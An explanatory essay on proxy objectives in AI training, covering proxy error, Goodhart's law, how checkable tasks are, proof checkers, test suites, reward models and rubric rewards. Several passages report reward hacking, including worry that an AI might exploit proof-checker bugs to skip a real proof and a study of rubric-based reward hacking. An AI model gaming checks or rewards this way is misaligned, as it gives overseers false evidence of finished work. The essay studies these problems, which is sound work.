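# Proxy objectives in AI: why some tasks are easier to codify than others

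## What a proxy objective is

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable criterion that developers optimise or check in place of what they want from an AI system. A company that wants working software may reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests. A company that wants a helpful chatbot may reward the answers that paid raters prefer, and a video site that wants satisfied viewers may count clicks. The true objective is what the designer, the users or the people affected want from the task, whether or not anyone can write it down. Proxy error is the difference between how the proxy scores an outcome and how good that outcome is by the true objective. This error is close to zero for some tasks and large for others. When it is large, nobody knows exactly how large, because calculating it would require a direct measure of the true objective, and developers use the proxy because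 they lack one.

### One task at three levels

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain the idea with the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to get from one place to another within a certain time without damage to it or anything around it. The robot's software needs a formula, so the designer writes one that penalizes slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place, and encourages the robot to keep some distance from other objects. This formula, called the design specification, is the proxy. The revealed specification is what the robot does when it runs.

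The formula replaces "don't break anything" with "keep your distance", which is a different requirement. It also has no term for the state of the mug, so a robot that cracked the mug by gripping it too hard would still get a perfect score if it delivered the mug promptly to the right spot without going near anything else. The designer could add terms for grip force and spilled coffee, and each addition would bring the formula closer to the wish without guaranteeing that the list was complete.

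*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits the distinction between ideal and design specifications to Ortega and Maini, who drew it in 2018. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives the levels plainer names: wishes, blueprint and behaviour. It calls a mismatch between wishes and blueprint outer misalignment. If the robot cracks the mug and still scores perfectly, for example, the formula is at fault. A mismatch between blueprint and behaviour is inner misalignment. If the robot leaves the mug in the wrong place even though the formula penalises that, the training fell short.

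People set proxy objectives for each other too. Rudner and Toner give the example of managers who want their staff to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly session on it. The staff attend but mostly ignore the session.

### How training uses a number

A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve a score. Google's beginner lesson *Linear regression* uses a model that predicts a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon by starting at 34 and subtracting 4.6 for every thousand pounds of weight. For a car weighing 2,370 pounds, it predicts 23.1, while the true figure is 24. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Here it is the square of the error, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

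Changing the 4.6 to 4.3 would raise the prediction to 23.8 and cut the loss on this car to about 0.04. It might also make the predictions for other cars worse, so training adds up the loss over many examples and looks for parameters that make the total small. It does this by repeating a cycle, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes for neural networks. The system makes predictions for a batch of examples, compares each with the correct answer and combines the losses. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the combined loss. This search for better parameters is called optimisation. It can also be used to maximise a score, because that is the same as minimising the score's negative.

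In supervised learning, such as the car model, every training example comes with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from it. In reinforcement learning, the system has no right answer to copy. It acts and then receives a number, called the reward, for how well things went. The Gureckis Lab's teaching notes compare the reward to a grade, which goes up when a student does better but does not show how to answer any particular question. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as a loop in which the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and one step later gets its reward and faces a new state. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and anything that came before it, and the action is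 a reply.

The reward can come from a fixed check such as a unit test, from a second model that predicts human ratings, or from a written list of criteria. Each method relies on someone's assumption about what the reward represents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the assumption behind chatbot training that the judgements of hired labellers in a controlled setting mirror the desires of eventual users. Training uses only the labellers' judgements, so when two policies earn the same reward, it has no basis for favouring the one users would prefer.

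### Learning error and proxy error

Trained systems fall short for two quite different kinds of reason, and the vocabulary invites people to mix them up. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well models learn from data, has a standard account of the first kind. It takes the objective as given and asks why a trained model does worse on it than the best conceivable model would. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, separate three contributions:

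- Approximation error comes from the kind of model. If fuel economy falls along a curve as weight rises, no straight line will fit it exactly.
- Estimation error (Jiao and colleagues call it statistical error) comes from having a finite sample. Fifty cars give a less reliable line than fifty thousand.
- Optimisation error comes from the search, which may stop before it reaches the best parameters for the sample.

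Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the split as a sum. Let $L(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ over all the cases the objective covers. Let $f^*$ be the best possible model of any kind, $f_{\text{class}}$ the best of the chosen kind, $f_{\text{sample}}$ the one of that kind that does best on the training sample, and $\hat f$ the one that the training run actually produced. Then

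$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_{\text{sample}})}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{L(f_{\text{sample}})-L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

(Maier and colleagues mark all three terms as never negative. That seems wrong for the optimisation term, since stopping a search early can yield a model that does better on new cases than the one that fits the sample best. Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring optimisation error on the training sample, at the price of getting an upper bound in place of an equation. Nothing below depends on it.)

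Every term uses the same $L$, so if $L$ measures the wrong thing, all three errors can be zero and the system can still be bad at its job. Suppose the fuel figures came from a test rig, but the buyer cares about mileage on the road. A model with no error on the rig's readings could still be wrong about road mileage. This remaining error is proxy error. People sometimes call it "approximation error" too, because the proxy approximates the goal, but a larger network can reduce only approximation error in the strict sense, not proxy error.

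If a proxy gives an outcome $x$ the score $P(x)$ and the outcome's real worth is $U(x)$, the proxy error at $x$ is $P(x)-U(x)$. A proxy that overrates every outcome by the same amount does no harm, because the best outcome still scores highest. The error does harm when it differs between outcomes by enough to rank a worse one above a better one. In practice, $U$ rarely has a numerical scale, so people can observe the error only as a wrong ranking.

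The usual illustration is a cow detector. If every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and no other picture contains grass, a program that detects grass labels all of them correctly, but it will miss a cow on a beach. On photographs like those in the collection, it has no approximation error, because the model can represent a rule that gets everything right. It has no estimation error, because another million such photographs would change nothing, and no optimisation error, because its score is already perfect.

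Real classifiers have shown a milder version of this. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) mainly studied pictures from twenty camera traps, and found that systems trained at a handful of sites recognised animals poorly at new ones. It also tested an image classifier on photographs of cows, with results reproduced in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022). The classifier labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or more. In another seaside picture, it identified the cow only as a "mammal".

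Developers can easily miss such a failure because they normally test a model on examples held back from the same collection they trained it on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a toy case in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it had learned positions, so it fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved. A network could have scored well on the original test by using shape, position or even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), so the score could not show which rule this one was using.

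Sources disagree about how to classify the failure of a cow detector that has learned to detect grass. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines a proxy as a loss function together with a distribution of data, so a collection with no beach cows makes the proxy faulty. Maier and colleagues discuss a near-identical case, in which a model recognises insects only against foliage, and classify it as estimation error because the training data failed to represent the world. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as the objective. One practical test for separating a faulty proxy from estimation error is whether more data of the same kind would fix the failure, and it would not fix the cow detector. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's definition also seems better for asking which goals people can write down, because whoever picks the photographs is writing down part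 of the goal.

The main example is driving, where proxy error and learning error interact. The true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to state that as a loss function, so developers train a model to imitate human drivers. Many humans roll slowly through stop signs, and a model that imitated them perfectly would too. It would have proxy error but no learning error.

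Rare hazards, by contrast, have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a hazard appears once in 100,000 situations, human drivers steer around it, and a model gives even odds to steering around it and hitting it. The usual loss for such predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the human did. The model's uncertainty therefore adds 0.69 to the loss on that one occasion, or about 0.000007 averaged over all situations. Better predictions of where people drive within a wide lane might lower the average loss by 0.001, which is more than a hundred times as much. Training on this loss would therefore select a model that predicts lane position well, even if it is deadly around hazards. A perfect imitator would swerve where people swerve, but no real model is perfect, and the proxy determines which errors training leaves uncorrected.

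### Goodhart's law and the claim about automation

Goodhart's law, the best-known statement of how a proxy can fail, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart wrote the original in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. As Central Banking quotes it, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". His estimate of Britain's demand for money had broken down within a couple of years, and he had noticed that in most developed countries the measure of money that became least reliable was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to watch. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls the law as a "jocular footnote" to a conference in Australia.

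Applied to AI, the law means that a proxy may track the true objective across every outcome anyone has examined, but stop tracking it once a system is trained to score highly on the proxy. Combined with the idea of proxy error, this leads to a broader claim about automation, that machines first take over the tasks with little proxy error, and that developers who optimise a poor proxy anyway get results nobody wanted.

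Rudner and Toner wrote in 2021 that many of the tasks with the greatest progress over the previous decade were ones where good-enough proxies were relatively easy to find. Their examples were image classification, where the proxy is the number of mislabelled training pictures, and language, where it is the prediction of the next word. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gave proving a precisely stated theorem as the extreme case, since with a sound proof checker, passing the check and having a valid proof are the same thing. However, probably few people would have picked next-word prediction as a good proxy for sensible conversation before it worked. If "good enough" only means that machines have since learned to do the task, Rudner and Toner's claim is circular. Testing it requires a way to judge proxies beforehand.

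Some of the three parts could be true while others are false. Tasks might differ enormously in proxy error while cheap data or high wages determined which ones machines took over first. The predicted order might hold even if poor proxies did no damage, for example because systems trained on them were so plainly useless that nobody deployed them. Poor proxies could also do damage even if the predicted order were wrong. Social media companies use machine learning to choose what people see, with time on the site and clicks as its targets, which Rudner and Toner describe as a poor match for what anyone would want from a feed. If they are right, the feeds are evidence that poor proxies do harm. They are also evidence against the predicted order, because companies automated them early.

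## What makes a task easy or hard to codify

A task's codifiability is how closely and how easily someone can express its true objective as a proxy, meaning a criterion that a machine can apply. People can estimate it before any machine has done the task by considering how they would check the finished work. A close proxy is often hard to apply. Counting the words in a history essay is easy but indicates almost nothing about its quality. A panel of ten historians would judge the quality much more accurately, but training may need a million judgements, and nobody could convene the panel that many times.

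### Properties of a checkable task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei listed five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task. The first is that everyone agrees what good solutions are. The second is that checking a solution takes seconds, and the third is that many solutions can be checked at once. The fourth, which Wei calls low noise, is that the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution. The fifth is that the score is continuous, so it ranks a very good solution above a fairly good one.

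Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a shorter list that November in *Verifiability*. He thinks of training as practice, for which the environment has to be resettable, so the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one.

The lists overlap because Wei's fast, parallel checks are much of what makes practice efficient, though Karpathy's "efficient" also covers the attempt itself. A program might grade a robot's folded shirt instantly, but the robot still takes a minute to fold it. Only Karpathy lists resetting, probably because Wei had puzzles and programs in mind, where starting over takes no time or effort.

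The more important difference is that only Wei lists agreement and low noise. Karpathy's "rewardable" condition requires only that an automatic score exists. His examples of verifiable tasks include time spent watching videos, alongside mathematics and code. A feed that maximises viewing time meets all three of his conditions, even if viewing time is a poor measure of what viewers want.

How soon the outcome becomes visible should be considered separately from how long it takes to check, because a check that is quick to run may still have to wait years for the outcome.

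Wei's "low noise" covers both random and systematic errors. If a test fails a correct program at random one time in ten, running it three times and taking the majority result cuts the error rate to about 3%. Random errors like this slow training down but largely cancel over many attempts. A test suite that never tries an empty file misses the same bugs however often it runs, so this kind of gap is the more serious source of proxy error.

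Graded scores matter most when success is rare. If a system solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is a 98% chance that sixteen attempts will all fail, and a pass-or-fail check cannot distinguish the better failures from the worse. Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems gives a continuous score, which helps in comparing models but not with a single problem that no attempt solves. His example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Every arrangement requires an outer hexagon of a definite size, so even a slight improvement scores higher. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on such problems.

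### Checking compared with doing

Many tasks take much less work to check than to do, which Wei calls asymmetry of verification. Someone solving a Sudoku may have to try and abandon many candidate numbers. To check a finished grid, a person reads the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and confirms that each contains every digit from 1 to 9. Adding two 900-digit numbers has no such advantage, because the obvious way to check the sum is to add them again. (Casting out nines, the old schoolroom check on digit sums, is easier but misses swapped digits.)

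Sometimes checking a solution is harder than proposing one. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people in general. Wei also suggests that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Hiring more fact-checkers would speed up that work, because they could divide the essay among them, but running more diet trials at once would still take years.

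Preparation can make work easier to check. With an answer key, a marker can check a solution to a competition mathematics problem at a glance. With a thorough set of test cases, nobody has to read through a program to see whether it works. In both cases someone does the hard part once, in advance. If a mathematician spends ten hours on an answer key and a computer then uses it to check a million attempts, the human labour comes to 0.036 seconds per attempt. But if the key contains a wrong answer, the computer will mark every correct solution to that problem as wrong.

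Preparation helps less when many answers are acceptable. Wei's example is naming a Dutch soccer player. A list of famous players would cover most answers, but someone would still have to look up a correct answer that isn't on it. For the diet, the only useful preparation would be the trial itself, and its result would apply only to that diet.

Karpathy argues that the best clue to whether computers will take over a job is now whether its results can be checked. In the 1980s, the best clue was whether someone could specify the job's steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. With machine learning, people supply the objective, and training searches for a program that meets it.

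### Difficulties that better measurement does not remove

Answer keys and test suites help when people know what they want but have no easy way to check whether they got it. Some tasks are hard to codify because people cannot put what they know into words, cannot foresee what will happen, or want different things.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about knowledge that people cannot put into words in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). Cyclists can keep their balance without being able to say how, even if their theory of it is entirely wrong. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, though almost any description they give would fit millions of others. British police at the time had witnesses pick the closest eyes, lips and chin from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

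Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to say everything it consists of, because teaching relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. To that extent the teacher has not defined what the pupil is to do, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell. The better-known version of the idea, that "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his *The Tacit Dimension*.

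People can do many tasks without being able to state the rules they follow, an obstacle to automation that economists call Polanyi's paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) connects the name with a 2014 paper by the economist David Autor. The obstacle was severe for hand-written software, because programmers cannot write down rules they do not know. Machine learning gets around much of it. People who cannot explain how they recognise a face can still say whose face it is, and a developer can train a system on their answers.

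A task remains hard to codify when both doing it and judging it depend on tacit knowledge. An experienced editor may see that a paragraph is dull but be unable to state a rule for dullness, and counting the paragraph's words and clauses more precisely will not produce one. Developers can have the editor judge the paragraphs, which is slow and expensive, or train a model on a sample of the editor's judgments. The model may be very good at judging paragraphs like those in the sample, but there is no written standard for checking its judgments of other paragraphs.

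*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) addresses unforeseen situations by comparing a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every state of the world. Economists and legal scholars think writing one is usually impossible, because people cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and a court cannot verify some facts at a reasonable cost. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither party means it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

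The paper applies this to a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid per box would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel guilty.

A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes might break a vase in its way. A designer could add a penalty for disturbing anything, but sparing the vase would be wrong if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed and the robot had to break the vase to deliver it in time. Sparing it might still be right if the patients considered the vase sacred. Even if cameras recorded every breakage perfectly, someone would have to decide how much each one mattered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield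 conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument shows that a reward will have gaps, but not that the gaps will be large. Human contracts are also incomplete, and people still trade under them. A current language model has also been trained on a lot of text that reflects how people feel about broken vases, so it would probably avoid breaking one even without a specific penalty. This is close to the remedy they proposed, a system that consults norms outside its own reward. But the reward would still be just as incomplete, and further training on it could weaken the model's tendency to follow those norms.

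Disagreement about values is the most stubborn of these difficulties, because there may be no single true objective for a proxy to match. Suppose three parents must choose what a school should emphasise. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Ana: reading, mathematics, play
- Ben: mathematics, play, reading
- Cleo: play, reading, mathematics

Suppose three people rank reading, mathematics and play. Two prefer reading to mathematics, two prefer mathematics to play, and two prefer play to reading. Even if a survey recorded all three rankings without error, a majority vote would not pick a best option. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a long line of work in economics to make the general point that no coherent measure of social welfare can come from individuals' own assessments alone. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and the result will conflict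 with some people's values. The proxy error of any measure therefore depends on whose objective it is meant to track.

### Five tasks compared

Five tasks, from the most codifiable to the least, compare roughly as follows.

| Property | Formally stated theorem | Software bug | Summary of a report | Driving | Teaching a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Full | High | High on errors, low on emphasis | High on crashes, lower on manners | Low beyond basic skills |
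| Cost of one check | Computer time | Computer time | About the time it takes to read the report | Low for speed, high for safety | Low for an exam, high for anything broader |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | With enough readers | In simulation | For exams |
| Low noise | Almost exact | As good as the tests | Varies with the reader | Good for traffic rules, poor for rare hazards | Poor |
| Graded score | No | Share of tests passed | Ratings | Yes | Exam marks |
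| Fresh start | Yes | Yes | Yes | In simulation | No |
| Outcome visible | At once | Symptom at once, side effects later | Errors soon, omissions perhaps never | After many miles | After years |

To prove a theorem in a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows logically. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so using its verdict as a proxy for validity introduces no error. The main property this task lacks is a graded score, because a proof with one gap fails just as a blank page does.

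Proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them during 2026, and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug to avoid writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do this without being explicitly asked. One remedy is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to use a checker that has itself been formally proved correct, such as the one Breitner built.

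A sound checker also cannot verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The rule that subtracting a number and adding it back changes nothing is therefore false, since 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of formal problem statements, lists this as one of several sources of error. Others are missing brackets, omitted assumptions, and typos repeated in the mathematical literature, which even a faithful translation would reproduce.

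Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. If the formal statement is false, a sound checker will accept no proof of it, and the repeated failures are a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements in a library of statistical theory. They had survived several rounds of an AI system's review of its own work. The system kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were wrong.

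If the formal statement is true but easier than the intended one, a proof of it will still be accepted. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a widely used set of competition problems, found sixteen problems that had no solution as written. It also found problems that the translator had made easier, for example by asking for a proof only about non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers.

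Certifying a proof therefore involves more than running the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four tests for interpreting claims that a proof has been checked in Lean, and warns that readers need to run tests before relying on AI-written code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the results of applying the four tests to a proof of 17 million lines. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement, which came from Lean's shared mathematics library. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. People therefore had to understand only the statement, a line or two plus the definitions it uses, and could leave the proof to machines. Some proxy error is still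 possible, but only in the statement and its definitions, which are short enough for experts to read closely.

To check a bug fix, a developer can write a test that fails because of the bug, then accept a repair if that test and all the older ones pass. The tests are quick to run, and each attempt can start from a fresh copy of the code. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of optimised code that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an input that nobody tested. A formal proof could cover every input, but someone would first have to state exactly what the program should do, which can itself be difficult.

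A summary of a report should contain nothing false and leave out nothing important. A checker can find false statements by comparing each sentence with the report, but has to read the whole report to find omissions. At two minutes a page, reading a sixty-page report takes two hours, while a machine can write the summary in seconds. A rater who skips the reading can judge little beyond whether the summary reads well. Someone who has read the report can list ten points that any summary should include, and other people can then check hundreds of summaries against the list. But a hospital's finance director and its head nurse might want different lists for the same report.

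**Driving.** Some parts of driving are easy to score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a designer can reasonably reward a car for arriving as fast as possible without speeding or crashing, but that it is difficult to reward the car for accommodating other drivers to keep traffic flowing. Safety is also hard to measure because crashes are rare. If a careful car averages one serious crash per million miles and a dangerous car averages two, the careful car has about a 90% chance of driving 100,000 miles without one and the dangerous car about 82%, so a clean record does little to distinguish them. Simulators provide many more miles and let developers replay a near miss repeatedly, but simulated pedestrians behave as the simulator's designers expected, so simulators are weakest on situations nobody foresaw.

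Teaching a child is harder to codify than it looks from exams, which are cheap, quick and graded, and which thousands of children can take at once. Parents who agree about reading and arithmetic may disagree about obedience, ambition or religion. Nobody can teach the same child the same year twice to compare two methods, and other children have different homes and abilities. Some of the most important results appear only in adulthood, after dozens of other influences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because paying for scores would draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving.

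### The same work under different descriptions

How easy a task is to codify depends on how it is framed. It is hard to check whether someone has taught a child well, but easy to check whether the child's spelling mark has gone up. Proving a given theorem is among the easiest tasks to codify, while finding a theorem worth proving is harder because it depends on mathematical taste. Narrowing a task's description can make the check nearly perfect without bringing the result any closer to what people wanted, because the error is now in the description rather than the check.

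A layperson can verify only part of Wei's example of a large website. He writes that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, but that any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but it takes a specialist to find out whether the site leaks passwords or would stay up if ten million people visited at once. The engineers spend a good part of those years on such things.

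The same task can also differ between occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rates how feasible it would be to train AI on each task in US occupations. It gives "draft written correspondence" different ratings for a legal secretary and a chief executive. The secretary's letters mostly follow templates, while the executive's may commit the company to a strategy.

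"Pass these tests" and "write maintainable software" can require changes to the same file, but they are different tasks. A computer can check within minutes whether the tests pass. Software is maintainable if other people can change it later without great expense or new faults, possibly for a purpose nobody has thought of yet. Experienced programmers often recognise such code without being able to state a complete rule for it. They also disagree about how much effort to spend now to make future changes easier, and passing the tests doesn't resolve that disagreement.

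## How goals are turned into training signals

When a fixed check captures the goal, a computer can produce the reward automatically. No fixed check captures a goal like maintainable software, so developers have to build the reward from human input, such as examples of good code, judgments about which of two solutions is better, or a list of points to look for. Each type of input introduces a different kind of proxy error.

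### Fixed checks

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed procedure that scores the output, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The developer supplies the tasks and a checker for each. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a typical collection for software. Each of its 1,000 repository tasks pairs a frozen copy of a real code repository with a request for a change. Hidden tests check both the requested change and the existing behaviour. Another 700 tasks require a finished product in a command-line environment, and experts wrote the hidden checkers for these.

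Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the starting state and the checker all have to fit together. *UI-Mate* (2026) automates this for AI systems that operate software through its screen. Each task has a starting state, a finished state and a checker program that inspects the computer and must return 0 at the start and 1 at the finish. These conditions catch broken checkers but not incomplete ones. Suppose the instruction is to move a meeting to Tuesday and tell the attendees. A program that checks only the calendar would meet both conditions, but it would also reward a system that moved the meeting and told nobody. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a stage that tests whether each checker captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference solution.

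Most of the experiments below train models with some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards for several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. An error that shifts every score by the same amount also cancels out, but the model learns from an error that favours some attempts just as it learns from a correct score.

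### Formulas and examples

Sometimes a developer can measure several things that matter but has no test for success as a whole. A hand-written reward combines these measurements in a formula, with terms and weights chosen by the developer. Bad weights can cause proxy error, as can missing terms. For the mug-carrying robot, the formula might give 100 points for delivery to the right place and subtract 2 for every second and 30 for every object touched. A run that takes 20 seconds and touches nothing scores 60. A run that takes 4 seconds and brushes against one object scores 62, so the robot learns to hurry. That may be fine if the object is a cushion, but it is a mistake if the object is a full glass of wine, and the formula penalizes both touches equally.

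Developers still combine simple rules of this kind with other rewards when they train language models. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero for any answer that exceeds a length limit, gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages.

Imitation doesn't require a formula for the goal, so it suits tacit skills. The developer collects recordings of people doing the task and trains the model to predict what they did, using the same logarithmic loss as for the driving model. Language models get their initial training this way, on enormous amounts of text. If a model gives the next word a probability of 0.2, its loss on that word is 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.4 cuts the loss to 0.92.

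A model trained to predict what people wrote learns their mistakes along with their skills, just as a model trained on drivers who roll through stop signs learns to do the same. Training also penalizes the model for improving on its examples, because a better proof than the one in the data counts as a wrong prediction.

### Human comparisons

Many people who couldn't write a good poem can say which of two poems is better. A reward model makes use of this. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and developers train a model to give each answer a score that fits the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

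$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters choose A over B three times in four. The formula fits this result if A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If they choose B over C two times in three, B's score is higher than C's by ln 2, or about 0.69. A's score is then about 1.79 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that raters would choose A over C six times in seven, although no rater has compared the two.

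In practice, the reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. Its loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. If it scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5, it predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks A. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. After training on enough comparisons, the network can score answers that no rater has seen, which makes it practical to use on millions of attempts.

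This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward model can therefore rank two answers without showing whether either is good enough to use.

The formula also assumes that all the answers lie on one scale. The three people's majority preferences among reading, mathematics and play ran in a circle, so no single scale fits them. To match the two-to-one choices, each option would have to score 0.69 higher than the next all the way round the circle, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, so the disagreement disappears from the training signal.

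Raters also introduce error. If paid raters or users of a released product tend to pick the more confident answer when they can't tell which is right, confident answers earn higher scores. Another error arises because the network that scores answers has learned only from answers like those the raters compared. As training moves the model away from such answers, its score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving.

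### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a list of questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. In their terms, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic one breaks each quality into yes-or-no items.

For a rubric reward, someone writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. A judge, usually another language model, then decides which criteria the answer meets. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, a common formula for the reward is

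$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1. Suppose a user asks what to do about a mildly sprained ankle, and the model produces a long answer and a short one.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting the ankle | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs that call for a doctor | 3 | Met | Not met |
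| Suggests a cold pack | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Contains a false medical claim | −4 | Met | Not met |

The long answer scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.6 and the short one 5/10 = 0.5, so training favours the answer with the false claim even though the judge applied the rubric correctly. The rubric's writer gave two extra pieces of advice more weight than a false claim and did not penalise padding. If the judge had missed the false claim, the long answer would have scored the maximum of 1.

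One way to limit both problems is to stop good points from making up for serious faults. Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, mark some criteria as essential, and an answer that fails any of them gets no reward. If the absence of false claims were essential, the long answer about the ankle would get no reward. They also replace the judge with a fixed program wherever they can. If a criterion concerns a time or a number, a language model copies the value out of the answer and the program compares it with the target, which the language model never sees. Only the remaining criteria go to a judge, so a single task can have some parts that a program checks and others that need a judge. When every criterion has a fixed check, the method becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

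In tests on questions about images, this approach raised the average score across fifteen benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over verifiable rewards alone, depending on the training data.

### Bad judges and bad rubrics

A training run on a rubric can go wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the data company Scale AI designed to distinguish these causes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and separately on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models, which took no part in training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any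 gap between its marks and the training judge's came from the judging.

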